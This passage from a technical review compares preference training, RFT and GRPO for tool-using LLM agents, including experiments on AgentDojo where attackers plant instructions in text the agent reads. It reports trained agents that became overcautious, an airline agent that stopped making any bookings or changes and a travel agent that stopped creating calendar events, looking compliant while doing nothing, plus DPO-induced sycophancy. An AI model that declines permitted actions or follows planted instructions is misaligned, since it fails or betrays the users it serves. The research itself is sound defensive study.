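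ETO beats RFT by 1.3 points on average, and IPR adds another 0.3. For the 1.5B model, ETO and IPR are nearly equal, at 55.4 and 55.5. Moving from whole trajectories to single steps therefore gained almost nothing here, whereas IPR beat ETO by 5.7 points in the GAIA experiment. One likely reason is that the step-level loss, as Gao and colleagues describe it, starts from a shared state but trains on everything that follows, so it also penalizes good actions late in a failed continuation. Davinci-Tool and CSO avoid this by training only on the action that differed.

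Part of HPL's lead comes from the order of training. When Gao and colleagues mixed all the groups from the beginning, the 7B average fell by 2.5 points. The exact boundaries between subtasks mattered less. Cutting trajectories into groups of three actions averaged 66.3, one point below using GPT-4o's divisions, but did better on the seen ALFWorld tasks.

Collecting the labels takes much longer than training on them. For the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, training took less than half an hour with every method. Data collection for ETO took just over an hour and about 30,000 model calls, while the step-level comparisons for IPR took more than six hours and about 750,000 calls. HPL's groups took a little over three hours and about 221,000 calls, but HPL also uses the other two kinds of pair, so its total would be about a million calls.

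### Direct tests on one agent

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) directly compares SFT, whole-trajectory pairs and same-state pairs. The agent does simulated household tasks and has to avoid hazards, such as touching an electrical outlet with wet hands. Programs check whether it completed the task and whether it broke a safety rule.

When the agent breaks a rule, GPT-4o identifies the step responsible and explains the problem. The environment returns to that step, and the agent uses the explanation to write a safer action. Lee and colleagues then remove the explanation so the agent learns to prefer the safe action without being told about the hazard.

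The untrained agent completed 65.6% of the tasks, but only 3.1% safely. SFT on safe runs raised the share completed safely to 21.9%. Preference training on whole trajectories lowered it to zero, and it was still zero when both runs in each pair had completed the task. Preference training on pairs of decisions from the same state raised it to 28.1%. In one example, the agent had to wipe a dirty plate before putting a peach on it. After whole-trajectory preference training, it skipped the wiping. After SFT, it wiped the plate but then placed the peach repeatedly.

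The result is strong evidence against using whole-trajectory pairs for this purpose, since following a rule may depend on one action in an otherwise fine run. It is much weaker evidence that same-state pairs beat SFT. The percentages are consistent with a test of 32 tasks, which would mean nine safe successes for same-state pairs and seven for SFT. On two larger variations with new objects or distractions, same-state pairs led SFT by 0.8 and 3.5 points.

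Whole-trajectory pairs can still be useful alongside local ones. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide when to call a stored procedure, or skill. At points where the agent might call a skill, they forced it to call the skill in one branch and skip it in the other, then ran both branches to the end. They preferred a successful run to a failed one, and the shorter run if both succeeded. The second rule lets them form pairs when both runs succeed, but it also changes the goal from success alone to success in fewer steps.

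Chen and colleagues started from a Qwen3-8B agent that had already been trained with online reinforcement learning and solved 75.8% of ALFWorld tasks with skills available. After one round of training on whole-trajectory pairs, it solved 75.0%. Training on local pairs, taken from points where the model was uncertain, lowered the success rate to 70.3%, but training on both kinds together raised it to 82.8%. The local pairs appear to have taught the agent how to handle individual calls, while the whole-trajectory pairs kept it working towards the task. Song and colleagues found no such benefit from mixing the two kinds of pair on WebShop. However, they compared the model's action with the expert's, whereas Chen and colleagues let the same model finish both branches.

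## An experiment that changes only the rejected examples

Most of the experiments so far added information about failures while also changing the amount of training, the loss and sometimes the source of the chosen actions. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) isolates the effect of the rejected trajectories by training several agents with the same settings and the same chosen trajectories, changing only the rejected ones. The agents have to complete tasks without breaking a written policy. One program checks whether the task was completed, and another checks whether the policy was followed.

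### A checker compiled from a policy

The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools for banking, travel and office work. In many test cases, an attacker has planted instructions in text that the agent reads during the task. An agent that follows them acts for the attacker instead of the user.

AgentDojo has no policy, so Yu used a one-page policy for each of the three areas. Yu turned these into rules with the compiler from *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026). The compiler has a language model propose rules from the text five times, keeps the stable ones by majority vote, and uses simple programs to repair or discard any that can't work. In one earlier case, the model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that do the authenticating.

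A finished rule names tools and a condition. One banking rule, for example, forbids a payment if the user never named the recipient and the account history doesn't include them. The checker separates the user's messages from text that tools return, so planted text doesn't count as the user's permission. The checker runs without a language model and always gives the same verdict on the same trajectory.

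Yu collected 2,351 training trajectories from Qwen3-8B, with and without attacks. AgentDojo's check recorded whether each run completed the user's task, and the rule checker recorded whether any tool call broke the policy.

### Same chosen runs, different rejected runs

Yu first trained one agent with RFT on all successful runs and another only on successful runs that followed the policy. The second agent was the starting point and reference model for all the preference training. Every chosen trajectory was both successful and compliant, and the loss included an SFT term on it. The rejected trajectories came from one of four sources:

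- **Checker-chosen:** runs that broke a rule, cut off just after the first turn with a forbidden call.
- **Any failure:** runs that failed the user's task, whether or not they broke a rule, cut off at a random turn.
- **Violation-free failures:** runs that failed the task without breaking a rule, also cut off at a random turn.
- **Successful attacks:** runs in which AgentDojo recorded that the attacker's goal was reached, again with a random cut.

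The table shows results under attack on 23 user tasks kept out of training, each combined with every attack goal for its area (up to 255 cases). A violating trajectory contains at least one call that the checker would refuse, though the checker does not block calls here. Figures with a ± give the mean and standard deviation over three training seeds.

| Training | Rejected runs with a violation | Violating trajectories (%) | Task success (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
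|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2 | 35.5 | 12.4 |
| RFT on successes | – | 30.8 | 35.4 | 5.4 |
| RFT on compliant successes | – | 28.8 ± 2.0 | 40.2 ± 3.3 | 5.5 ± 1.2 |
| DPO, checker-chosen | 100% | 10.3 ± 0.9 | 39.9 ± 1.9 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| DPO, any failure | 55% | 20.2 ± 2.8 | 45.1 ± 0.2 | 1.2 ± 1.2 |
| DPO, violation-free failures | 0% | 31.9 ± 0.9 | 41.0 ± 3.4 | 6.5 ± 1.1 |
| DPO, successful attacks | 54% | 22.0 | 40.2 | 0.4 |

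Preference training alone did not make agents more compliant in this experiment. The agent trained on violation-free failures had the same chosen runs, SFT term and contrast between success and failure as the others, but its violation rate rose slightly, from 28.8% to 31.9%. Neither side of its pairs contained a violation, so the pairs gave it no information about violations. Replacing those failures with checker-selected ones lowered the rate to 10.3%, and the two sources that mixed violating and compliant runs produced rates in between.

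Using the checker only as a filter lowered the violation rate slightly, from 30.8% to 28.8%, because 499 of the 570 successful training runs already followed the policy. Most of what the checker could add was in the runs that RFT discards.

### How much the checker's own score can show

The violation rate is biased towards the agent trained on checker-selected examples, because the same checker selected the examples and measured the result. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) shows how large this bias can be. It compares DPO on verifier-guided pairs of summaries with DPO on random pairs. A local verifier put the rate of unsupported claims at 1.3% with guided pairs and 10.3% with random ones. When GPT-4o graded the summaries, the rates were 7.4% and 10.2%, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.8.

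AgentDojo's record of successful attacks gives Yu's experiment an independent measure. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time against the violation-free control, clearly more often than against the other three preference-trained agents (0.4% to 1.2%). But those three were about equal, and the agent trained on any failure completed more tasks than the one trained on checker-chosen examples (45.1% against 39.9%). The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rejected runs have to contain the unwanted behaviour, but weaker evidence that developers need a policy checker to find such runs, at least where most failures break the policy anyway. The checker matters more if developers also want to prevent violations that don't benefit an attacker.

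None of the differences is estimated very precisely, because there are only 23 test tasks. On the 230 cases that every agent finished without a technical error, the rate of violating trajectories was 26.6 percentage points lower when the checker chose the rejected examples than when the rejected examples were violation-free failures (95% interval, 11.0 to 44.9 points).

### Pair counts, cuts and transfer

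The violation-free control set had 73 pairs and the checker-chosen set had 113. When Yu reduced the larger set to 73, the violation rate was 6.2% and task success was 37.2%, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the difference. Even 28 pairs brought violations down to 17.3%, with task success at 38.0%. The mix of tasks still differed, with six banking pairs in the control set and 30 in the checker-chosen set, but the numbers of travel pairs were similar, at 51 and 57. The agent trained on the control set violated the policy in 45.2% of travel runs, the same as the untrained model, while the agent trained on checker-chosen pairs had no violations in travel runs.

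The position of the cut may also matter. Cutting the checker-chosen runs at a random turn instead of at the forbidden call raised the violation rate from 9.2% to 16.9% in a single seed, with task success almost unchanged at 39.8%. However, a random cut can fall before the forbidden call and leave the violation out of the rejected example, so the test doesn't show whether a precise cut helps or whether the violation only has to be included.

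The gain carried over to attacks that were worded differently. Violations fell from 37.7% to 11.0% and task success rose from 34.4% to 38.6%, while the violation-free control had 33.2% violations and 42.0% task success. The attackers' goals were the same as in training, though, so this doesn't test new kinds of attack.

In a harder test, Yu trained an agent only on banking and travel and tested it on office tasks. RFT lowered violations there from 34.8% to 28.8% and raised task success from 34.8% to 41.7%. Preference training then lowered violations to 16.7% and raised task success to 42.9%. An agent trained on all three areas reached 14.1% violations and 46.0% task success.

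Most of this transfer involved email and the calendar, two tools that the travel and office tasks share. The share of office runs with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, and the share with a forbidden calendar event fell from 22.6% to 8.3%. The share with a forbidden file deletion, which is possible only in the office tasks, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. The agent seems to have learned caution with particular tools more than a general rule to do only what the user asked.

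### An airline agent that stopped changing anything

Yu also tried the method on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the result reversed. Yu used 16 hand-written rules to label the training runs and measure violations. The RFT model had trained on successful runs by both a larger model, gemma-4-26B, and an earlier version of the agent. Yu tested each model three times on 20 tasks.

| Training | Task success (%) | Database changes per conversation | Changes that broke a rule (%) |
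|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 3.20 | 88.5 |
| SFT on airline runs | 23.3 | 0.73 | 40.9 |
| SFT on airline and retail runs | 35.0 | 0.75 | 33.3 |
| RFT | 40.0 | 0.78 | 46.8 |
| RFT, then DPO against rule-breaking runs | 31.7 | 0 | None made |
| RFT, then DPO against any failure | 30.0 | 0.40 | 41.7 |

Preference training with rule-breaking runs as the rejected examples lowered task success from 24 of 60 conversations to 19 (31.7%). The trained agent did not book, change or cancel anything in any of the 60 conversations. It could still pass tasks whose correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, so the trained agent's score may be no better than doing nothing.

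This agent stopped acting, but it would have looked perfect in a report that counted only violations. The problem wasn't visible in the training loss either. After four steps the loss was 0.44, compared with 0.65 for the control, so this agent learned to separate its pairs faster.

The control, which used any failure as the rejected example, also succeeded less often after training, so the rule labels can't fully explain the decline. It still made database changes, but only about half as many as before. Each result comes from one training run, and the RFT model's training data included runs on 11 of the 20 test tasks. Its 40.0% therefore probably overstates how well it would do on new tasks, and some of the later drop may come from losing memorised solutions. The complete absence of database changes with the rule labels is harder to attribute to chance.

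### When a checker's verdict is useful

Yu draws two conditions from the contrast between the benchmarks. The first is that success must not already imply compliance. On τ²-bench, a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails. Only 10 of 189 successful training runs broke a rule when the checker did not block calls, and only 1 of 152 did when it could, so filtering successful runs for compliance removes almost none of them. On AgentDojo, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a violation, so success and compliance overlap less.

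This condition also depends on which model produces the runs. Gemma-4-26B broke a rule in 17 of its 98 successful airline runs. This explains why a filter adds little, but not why the airline agent stopped acting, since failed runs can still show which actions to avoid.

The other condition is that the pairs must include both permitted and forbidden uses of a guarded action. Suppose every rejected run contains a cancellation without the customer's consent, and no chosen run contains a cancellation. "Get consent before cancelling" and "never cancel" then fit the pairs equally well, and the second is easier to learn. Chosen runs where the agent cancels after getting consent would rule out "never cancel". On the airline tasks, most rejected runs contained the kinds of change that the tasks require.

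A result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests that a few such examples may not be enough. For a given prompt, let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, drawn independently. The model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

A response that is equally common among the chosen and rejected responses keeps its original weight. If it is twice as common among the rejected ones, its weight falls by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$, which is 1,024 at $\beta=0.1$, the value Yu used. One pass through the data won't reach this optimum, and the SFT term works against it. But under this formula, DPO can nearly eliminate a useful action just because it is more common among the rejected responses.

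### Learned avoidance on travel tasks

The travel results on AgentDojo show the same problem in a milder form. Training on checker-chosen examples lowered violations from 45.2% to zero and successful attacks from 26.2% to zero, but it also lowered task success from 33.3% to 16.7%. The two test tasks that require an action both require creating a calendar event. The untrained model succeeded in 9 of 14 attempts at these tasks, while the trained agent succeeded in none because it had stopped creating calendar events.

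Across all three areas combined, success on tasks that need a change to the user's data barely changed, from 21.5% before training to 21.1% after, because an improvement on office tasks from 12.9% to 23.7% offset a fall to zero on travel tasks.

Yu's wider pool of training runs contained 25 legitimate calendar events, so having both legitimate and rejected uses was not sufficient. Yu then capped each tool's rejected examples at twice its number of legitimate uses. Overall task success rose to 43.9% with an 11.0% violation rate, but travel success stayed at 16.7%, and the model solved neither calendar task.

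The agent did not avoid every tool. Yu took 41 points from training runs where it could call a guarded tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target. The untrained model made the permitted call in 8 cases, the forbidden call in 23 and neither in 10. After training, these numbers were 10, 0 and 31. All ten permitted calls were payments or emails, and the agent withheld every hotel reservation and calendar event. (Thirteen of the 41 contexts also appeared in the rejected training runs, so this was not entirely a test on new material.)

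Preference training reduced task success more in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. RFT first raised the model's task success from 48.6% to 52.5% and lowered violations from 37.3% to 31.4%. Preference training then lowered violations to 10.2%, but task success fell to 38.0%.

Yu recommends keeping the checker active after training to block any remaining forbidden calls. With the checker active in Yu's test, no attack succeeded against either the RFT agent or the preference-trained one. Preference training reduced the share of runs in which the checker intervened from 29.1% to 8.8%, but it did not increase task completion, which was 37.8% for the RFT agent and 36.0% for the preference-trained agent.

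One possible remedy is to reward the correct alternative as well as penalise the violation. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning, penalising each forbidden action and crediting each step that a rule requires. It also starts with a few scripted demonstrations so that the agent can find the compliant behaviour. Compliance training doesn't have to reduce success. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used a rule-based score as a training reward and reports gains of 38 points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance on new task patterns.

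### Correct actions that the checker refused

Some of the actions counted as violations were ones the user had asked for. The travel rule for calendar events requires the user's messages to contain one of twelve request words, such as "schedule", "set" or "change". One test task asks the agent to "add an event", which contains none of them, so the checker refused the correct call. In banking, it refused a bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. On three office tasks, it refused calendar events or file shares because the user hadn't explicitly stated a title, participant or file identifier.

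Of the 71 successful training runs that counted as violations, 26 were refusals of this kind. They did not become rejected examples, because a pair needs a run that is both successful and compliant, and those tasks had none. But the agent also lost the chosen examples that would have shown it how to use these tools.

The refusals affect the test results too. When Yu let the checker block calls, the untrained model's successes on the two calendar tasks fell from 9 to 3. This suggests that about six of its 19 violating travel runs contained a correct action that the checker wrongly flagged. An agent that stops creating events also gets credit for avoiding these false violations. Six runs are about 2.5% of the test, so the main result would still hold after a correction, but the travel figures would look less impressive.

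The problem could be much larger with other policies. When Yu and colleagues tested compiled rules on a stronger agent without attacks, blocking lowered task success by 5.0 points on travel, 8.3 on banking and 22.5 on office work. On workplace chat, which they left out of the training experiment, task success fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Legitimate workplace chat tasks often involve people or links that the agent finds by reading, and the rules flag those as suspicious.

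Some rules are also too weak. The calendar rule checks only whether the user asked for some change, not for that specific event, so the checker can miss an event that an attacker requested. Yu suggests replaying the untrained model's runs through the checker before training and looking for requested actions that the checker refuses. Since Yu also helped build the compiler, and the travel and office policies were written with the benchmark's attack goals in mind, a test by other researchers with their own policy would be valuable.

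### Rejected actions the model would not have taken

In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested whether rejected actions add anything to supervised training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on office tasks, then continued with 300 more steps of either SFT or training that included preference pairs. The program that built the pairs could verify that each rejected action was wrong or wasteful.

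DPO made the agent more careful but worse at completing tasks. On 547 shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools, the number of payments, cancellations and refunds it made without the user's confirmation fell from 24 to 5, but its success rate fell from 83.7% to 67.1%. On a harder set of office tasks, its success rate fell from 81.3% to 78.7%. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the agent learned from the correct examples and that the rejected ones added nothing.

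Their rejected actions, though, were mostly constructed mistakes rather than the model's own. In an earlier round of the experiment, SFT had already lowered the log-probability of the rejected text by about 7 nats per token relative to the original model, or a factor of roughly 1,100 in probability per token. A model learns little from training to avoid something it would hardly ever do. By contrast, *Agentic-DPO*, which improved on SFT, rejects the model's own most probable mistake, and Li and colleagues' Critical Step Optimization builds its pairs from steps in the agent's own failed runs.

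Kovalenko and Redchych also varied the kind of mistake in the rejected examples while keeping everything else the same, using a loss that directly lowers the probability of the bad text. When every rejected example showed the agent falsely claiming to lack a tool, the trained agent called tools almost regardless of the request. It correctly declined 36.2% of requests that no available tool could meet, compared with 77.5% for the control. Yu's travel agent changed in the opposite direction, but the cause looks similar, in that the rejected examples changed how readily the agent acted in general, not just in the cases they were meant to correct.

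An experiment outside tool use separates common mistakes from rare ones. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) trained models to respond as counsellors when a client argues against changing a habit. A counsellor can fail by arguing with the client or by giving up on the goal. Chen and colleagues kept the same good responses as the chosen examples and varied which of these failures appeared in the rejected ones. A language model was the judge.

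Qwen3-8B argued in 35% of its own responses and gave up in 8.5%. Training against giving up changed little. When the model was trained against arguing, the judge preferred its respect for the client to the original model's in 61% of comparisons, but preferred its persistence with the goal in only 40%. Training against scripted failures taught the model to rank the pairs correctly but didn't change what it wrote. The rejected examples can't be the only cause of the lost persistence, because SFT on the good responses alone lowered the persistence figure to 35%.

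The overall quality of the rejected response seems to matter much less. A response can be much worse overall without containing the mistake the model needs to unlearn. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* kept the best of five chat responses as the chosen side and varied the quality of the rejected one. On one dataset, scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5. When the chosen response was varied instead, scores ranged from 25.8 to 36.5. On school mathematics, by contrast, *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports that harder rejected answers consistently produced better models when the correct answer was the chosen side.

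## Full training pipelines and the alternative of online reinforcement learning

The experiments so far mostly test one method at a time. Developers of complete agents run several kinds of training in sequence, and many of them follow supervised training with online reinforcement learning instead of preference training. Their reports describe how they use verifier results but rarely show how much each use contributed.

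### A research agent with a preference stage

In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, the MiroMind team (2026) trained agents to answer hard research questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code for up to 300 turns. Training starts from Qwen3 models and has four stages. The first, mid-training, teaches single steps, such as making a plan or summarising evidence. It is followed by SFT on expert trajectories, DPO with an SFT term, and GRPO.

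For the DPO stage, the SFT model attempts the training tasks. The team then pairs a trajectory that ends in the right answer with one that ends in a wrong answer to the same question. They set no rules about the number of steps or the length of the plan, because they found that such rules introduce biases and limit how well the agent generalises.

The team then filters both the chosen and the rejected trajectories. A chosen trajectory needs coherent reasoning and an explicit plan as well as the right answer. A rejected one must at least reach a valid final answer, and the team removes any trajectory that is repetitive, cut off or malformed. This resembles the clean setting in Shi and colleagues' DMPO experiments, where better rejected runs helped far more than a better loss. But the filter brings back some of the structure the team wanted to avoid. If every chosen trajectory has an explicit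 plan and some rejected ones don't, the model can learn to write plans whether or not those plans led to the right answers.

The loss is plain trajectory DPO plus the SFT term on the chosen trajectory. The smaller model, MiroThinker-1.7-mini, also learns from the preferences of a stronger model. The team says this worked better than standard DPO but gives no figures.

The team reports no scores from before and after the preference stage, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Across five benchmarks, the mini model performed 16.7% better on average than a predecessor of the same size, with about 43% fewer rounds of interaction. The team credits the mid-training stage, but the comparison covers the whole pipeline. The stages also use different questions. Those that weaker agents can solve go to early stages such as SFT, and those that stronger agents fail to solve go to later stages such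 as reinforcement learning.

### What GRPO shares with preference pairs

GRPO learns from the same contrast between passes and failures as DPO. Three of the eight attempts at Rossi's exchange passed, which gives 15 pairs of a pass and a failure. Each pass is in five pairs and each failure is in three. If every pair pushes its pass up and its failure down by one eighth, each pass moves by 5/8 = 0.625 and each failure by −3/8 = −0.375. These values equal the attempts' scores minus the group's average. GRPO then divides them by the standard deviation, which gives the weights of 1.29 and −0.77 from the earlier example.

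In general, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $i$, $r_i$ its score of 1 or 0, and $\bar r$ the average score of the $k$ attempts. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{passes }i}\ \sum_{\text{failures }j}(g_i-g_j)$$

The right-hand side is also the direction of trajectory DPO's first step on all the pairs from this task, if the model in training and the reference model are still identical. (The standard version of GRPO also divides each attempt's update by its length, which changes the direction somewhat.)

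After that step, DPO returns to the same 15 pairs and gives less weight to those the model already orders correctly, while GRPO discards the eight attempts and samples eight new ones from the changed model. If six of the new attempts pass, each pass has a weight of +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so training concentrates on the two mistakes the model still makes. A fixed dataset would still contain the five old failures, including some the model no longer produces.

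New attempts can also reveal side effects of training. Yu's airline agent stopped changing the database after preference training, and the fixed preference pairs could not correct this. If an agent stopped making changes during online training, it would fail the tasks that require them, and any attempt that still made the right change would get a large positive weight. But if no attempt made the change, all would fail and provide no learning signal for GRPO.

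The same thing happens when tasks become so easy that every attempt passes. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu and colleagues therefore train the model that invents tasks as well as the one that solves them. Part of the task-inventing model's reward is $1-|2\hat p-1|$, where $\hat p$ is the solver's pass rate. This term is highest for tasks that the solver passes half the time. On AppWorld, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way solved 59.67% of tasks, compared with 62.65% after reinforcement learning on tasks written by people.

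Negative examples can still cause problems in online training. In the GRPO stage of MiroThinker-1.7, the MiroMind team penalise the model for moving away from the reference model on tokens that are already improbable and belong to below-average attempts. Without this penalty, training could keep lowering the probability of those tokens and leave the agent with too little variety in its behaviour. The verifier in this stage isn't strictly a program, because a language model decides whether the agent's answer matches the stored one.

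### Offline methods on software tasks

*SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared RFT with two other ways of using test results from GitHub issues. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) uses single trajectories labelled good or bad instead of pairs, and makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less probable relative to a reference model. OREO (Offline Reasoning Optimization) is an offline reinforcement learning method that also learns to estimate the value of intermediate states.

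Their "RFT" is closer to SFT on verified expert trajectories than to the usual RFT, because the passing trajectories come from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model than the one being trained. KTO and OREO use DeepSeek-V3's passing trajectories as good examples, and a mixture of failed trajectories from DeepSeek-V3 and the model being trained as bad ones.

| Training | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
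|---|---|---|
| RFT | 1,000 | 16.2 |
| OREO | 1,800 | 17.0 |
| KTO | 1,800 | 17.2 |
| RFT | 2,000 | 18.0 |

RFT solved four more of the 500 tasks than KTO, and it had 200 more trajectories. With 500 tasks and scores near 18%, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so these results don't show that RFT is better. They suggest that adding failures brought no large gain.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues divided a fixed set of about 2,300 passing trajectories between RFT and a later OREO stage, and varied the split. Using all of them for RFT gave the best result, 21.2%. However, giving trajectories to OREO left fewer for supervised training. Developers who add a preference stage normally train on all the successes first and then reuse them in pairs, which this experiment didn't test.

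Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's own failures added noise, and that the successes, which all came from DeepSeek-V3, may have been too similar to one another. Because the successes and failures came from different models, the model could also have learned DeepSeek-V3's style, as in ETO.

The amount of demonstration data mattered more than the choice of method. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 16,639 unverified trajectories reached 22.8%, more than RFT reached with 2,300 verified ones. Verification did help at equal sample sizes. Training on 900 verified trajectories gave 15.87%, compared with 14.67% for 900 randomly chosen ones, averaged over three runs. Developers who can cheaply sample a stronger model may therefore gain more from adding demonstrations than from making better use of failures.

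### From filtered demonstrations to reinforcement learning

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) give scores for both stages of their pipeline. They had two strong models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempt each GitHub issue between three and twelve times. They kept the attempts that passed the tests, except very long ones and those with malformed actions. They also removed issues that the models always solved or always failed.

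Each remaining issue had at least one passing and one failing attempt, so Song and colleagues could have built preference pairs. Instead, they trained only on the passing attempts, then used GRPO on new attempts by their own model. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.2 |
| SFT, without the difficulty filter | – | 54.2 |
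| SFT, with the difficulty filter | 27.6 | 57.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 33.4 | 61.4 |

SFT accounted for 93% of the larger model's total gain, similar to its share for Davinci-Tool. GRPO added 3.6 points, or 18 tasks, the same as the difficulty filter. The smaller model gained 5.8 points from GRPO.

Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain from GRPO, because the benefit of more SFT data had begun to level off at about 48,000 examples and the SFT stage used about 60,000. After GRPO, the agent also ran and edited code more often and used more of its 150-turn limit. But when each agent made eight attempts and another model chose the best, the SFT agent solved 70.2% of tasks and the GRPO agent 70.8%. As in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training seems to have made the agent more reliable at problems it could already solve with several attempts.

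The *Agentic-DPO* timings showed that GRPO is slow, and here it also needed a lot of engineering. Each update used 32 tasks with four attempts per task, and one attempt could last 90 minutes. Song and colleagues spread about 13,000 software environments over several machines and excluded attempts that failed because an environment didn't start.

How unfinished attempts were scored also mattered. Early in GRPO training, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns, time or tokens before the agent submitted a patch. These attempts scored 0, even though the agent had already fixed the issue in 24.3% of them. Many of these agents were stuck in a cycle of writing and changing tests. Scoring these fixes as failures discouraged useful work, and training eventually collapsed. Song and colleagues solved this by submitting whatever patch existed at the cutoff and giving half credit if it passed.

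Scores like these show that a stage helped a particular model at a particular point. They don't show which method is best, because the stages differ in data and compute, and the later ones have less left to improve. A fair comparison would start again from the SFT model and train it on preference pairs or with more SFT, using the same budget as GRPO. Reports also tend to describe only the stages that developers kept, so a preference stage that they tried and dropped may go unreported.

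### Why many developers skip preference pairs

Song and colleagues list the training methods of 14 other open software agents. Eight used only SFT, and one combined it with mid-training. Three used SFT and reinforcement learning, and two used reinforcement learning alone. None is listed with a preference stage, although the short labels could leave one out.

According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning for agents with verifiable rewards because it shapes taste well but correctness poorly. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with SFT and then a variant of GRPO. A program can unambiguously check the response to every training prompt, so the model's developers saw no need for a separate reward model, whose errors could dominate the training signal.

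These are good arguments against using human taste or a learned reward where a program can check the result, but they don't apply to DPO on pairs labelled by the same program. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a reason to prefer online training even over that kind of DPO, which is that online training applies the reward to the model's current outputs rather than to a fixed dataset. Its developers chose online training over DPO even for open-ended replies, which a reward model has to score because no program can check their quality. They left agent tasks out of that stage because the reward model could not reliably judge complex requirements.

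Convenience is probably another reason. To collect preference pairs from its own model's attempts, a team needs tasks, resettable environments, a verifier and a model that sometimes succeeds, which is already most of what GRPO needs. *What Broke & Why* describes one case in which a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples was enough to produce a mixture of passes and failures.

Several developers kept a preference stage in 2026. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic research. They used DPO on pairs from pivotal decision points to prepare the agent for reinforcement learning on complete tasks. The same-state pairs provide more precise labels, and the later reinforcement learning trains the agent on new attempts.

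*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) puts DPO after reinforcement learning instead. A language model judge, rather than an executable verifier, scored the replies for the preference pairs. The team has published the model from each stage, so others can test what DPO changed.

OLMo 3, another open model, was trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of OLMo 3's DPO pairs, the preferred reply comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The source determines the label, as in Shi and colleagues' DMPO experiments. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 was more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users, and reinforcement learning did not undo this. DPO on pairs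 judged by GPT-4.1 led to less sycophancy than DPO on the pairs labelled by source.

These examples suggest that DPO remains common as a general stage of model training, though they are not a survey. DPO is used much less often on verifier-scored agent attempts.

### Online credit for single actions

GRPO usually gives every action in an attempt the same weight, so it has the same credit assignment problem as whole-trajectory DPO. Li and colleagues designed VICT to reduce this problem by using the separate checks inside the verifier. Developers first write an adapter that exposes these checks, then confirm that the checks together reproduce the original score on recorded and deliberately altered attempts.

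During training, a program looks for a small set of checks that explains the result. For an attempt that scored above its group's average, these are checks whose reversal would lower the score. For one that scored below, they are checks whose repair would raise it. The program links a check to an action only if the log shows that the action changed the relevant fact, revealed it, made it final or broke a rule. The weight of the action at turn $t$ in attempt $i$ is then

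$$\hat A_{i,t}=\hat A_i+\lambda\,\text{clip}(v_{i,t},-c,c)$$

where $\hat A_i$ is the usual GRPO weight and $v_{i,t}$ is the credit from the linked checks. The constant $\lambda$ scales this credit, and clipping keeps it between $-c$ and $c$.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the countertop. The verifier checks for the right object, the heating and the final place. Suppose the agent takes the egg from the fridge but puts it on the countertop cold. Taking the egg can receive positive credit, while placing it too early receives negative credit. Opening the fridge receives neither because no check depends on it, so that action keeps the full negative GRPO weight of the failed attempt, even though the agent had to open the fridge to reach the egg. In late training, only 18.6% of actions in ALFWorld and 15.3% in WebShop received any correction.

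The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs for the versions of VICT.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| VICT with shuffled links | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Direct reward for each passed check | 88.6 | 78.2 |
| VICT | 93.7 | 83.6 |

Shuffling the links between actions and checks removed nearly all of the gain, so the credit has to go to the right actions. Rewarding each passed check directly, without tracing it back to specific actions, gave more than two thirds of the gain. Developers whose verifier has several checks could try this much simpler method first.

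The adapters took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and VICT lengthened training by 12% to 17% on these two benchmarks. VICT requires a verifier that developers can split into separate checks, which rules out most model judges. A link between an action and a check also doesn't prove that the action caused the result, since several actions may support the same check.

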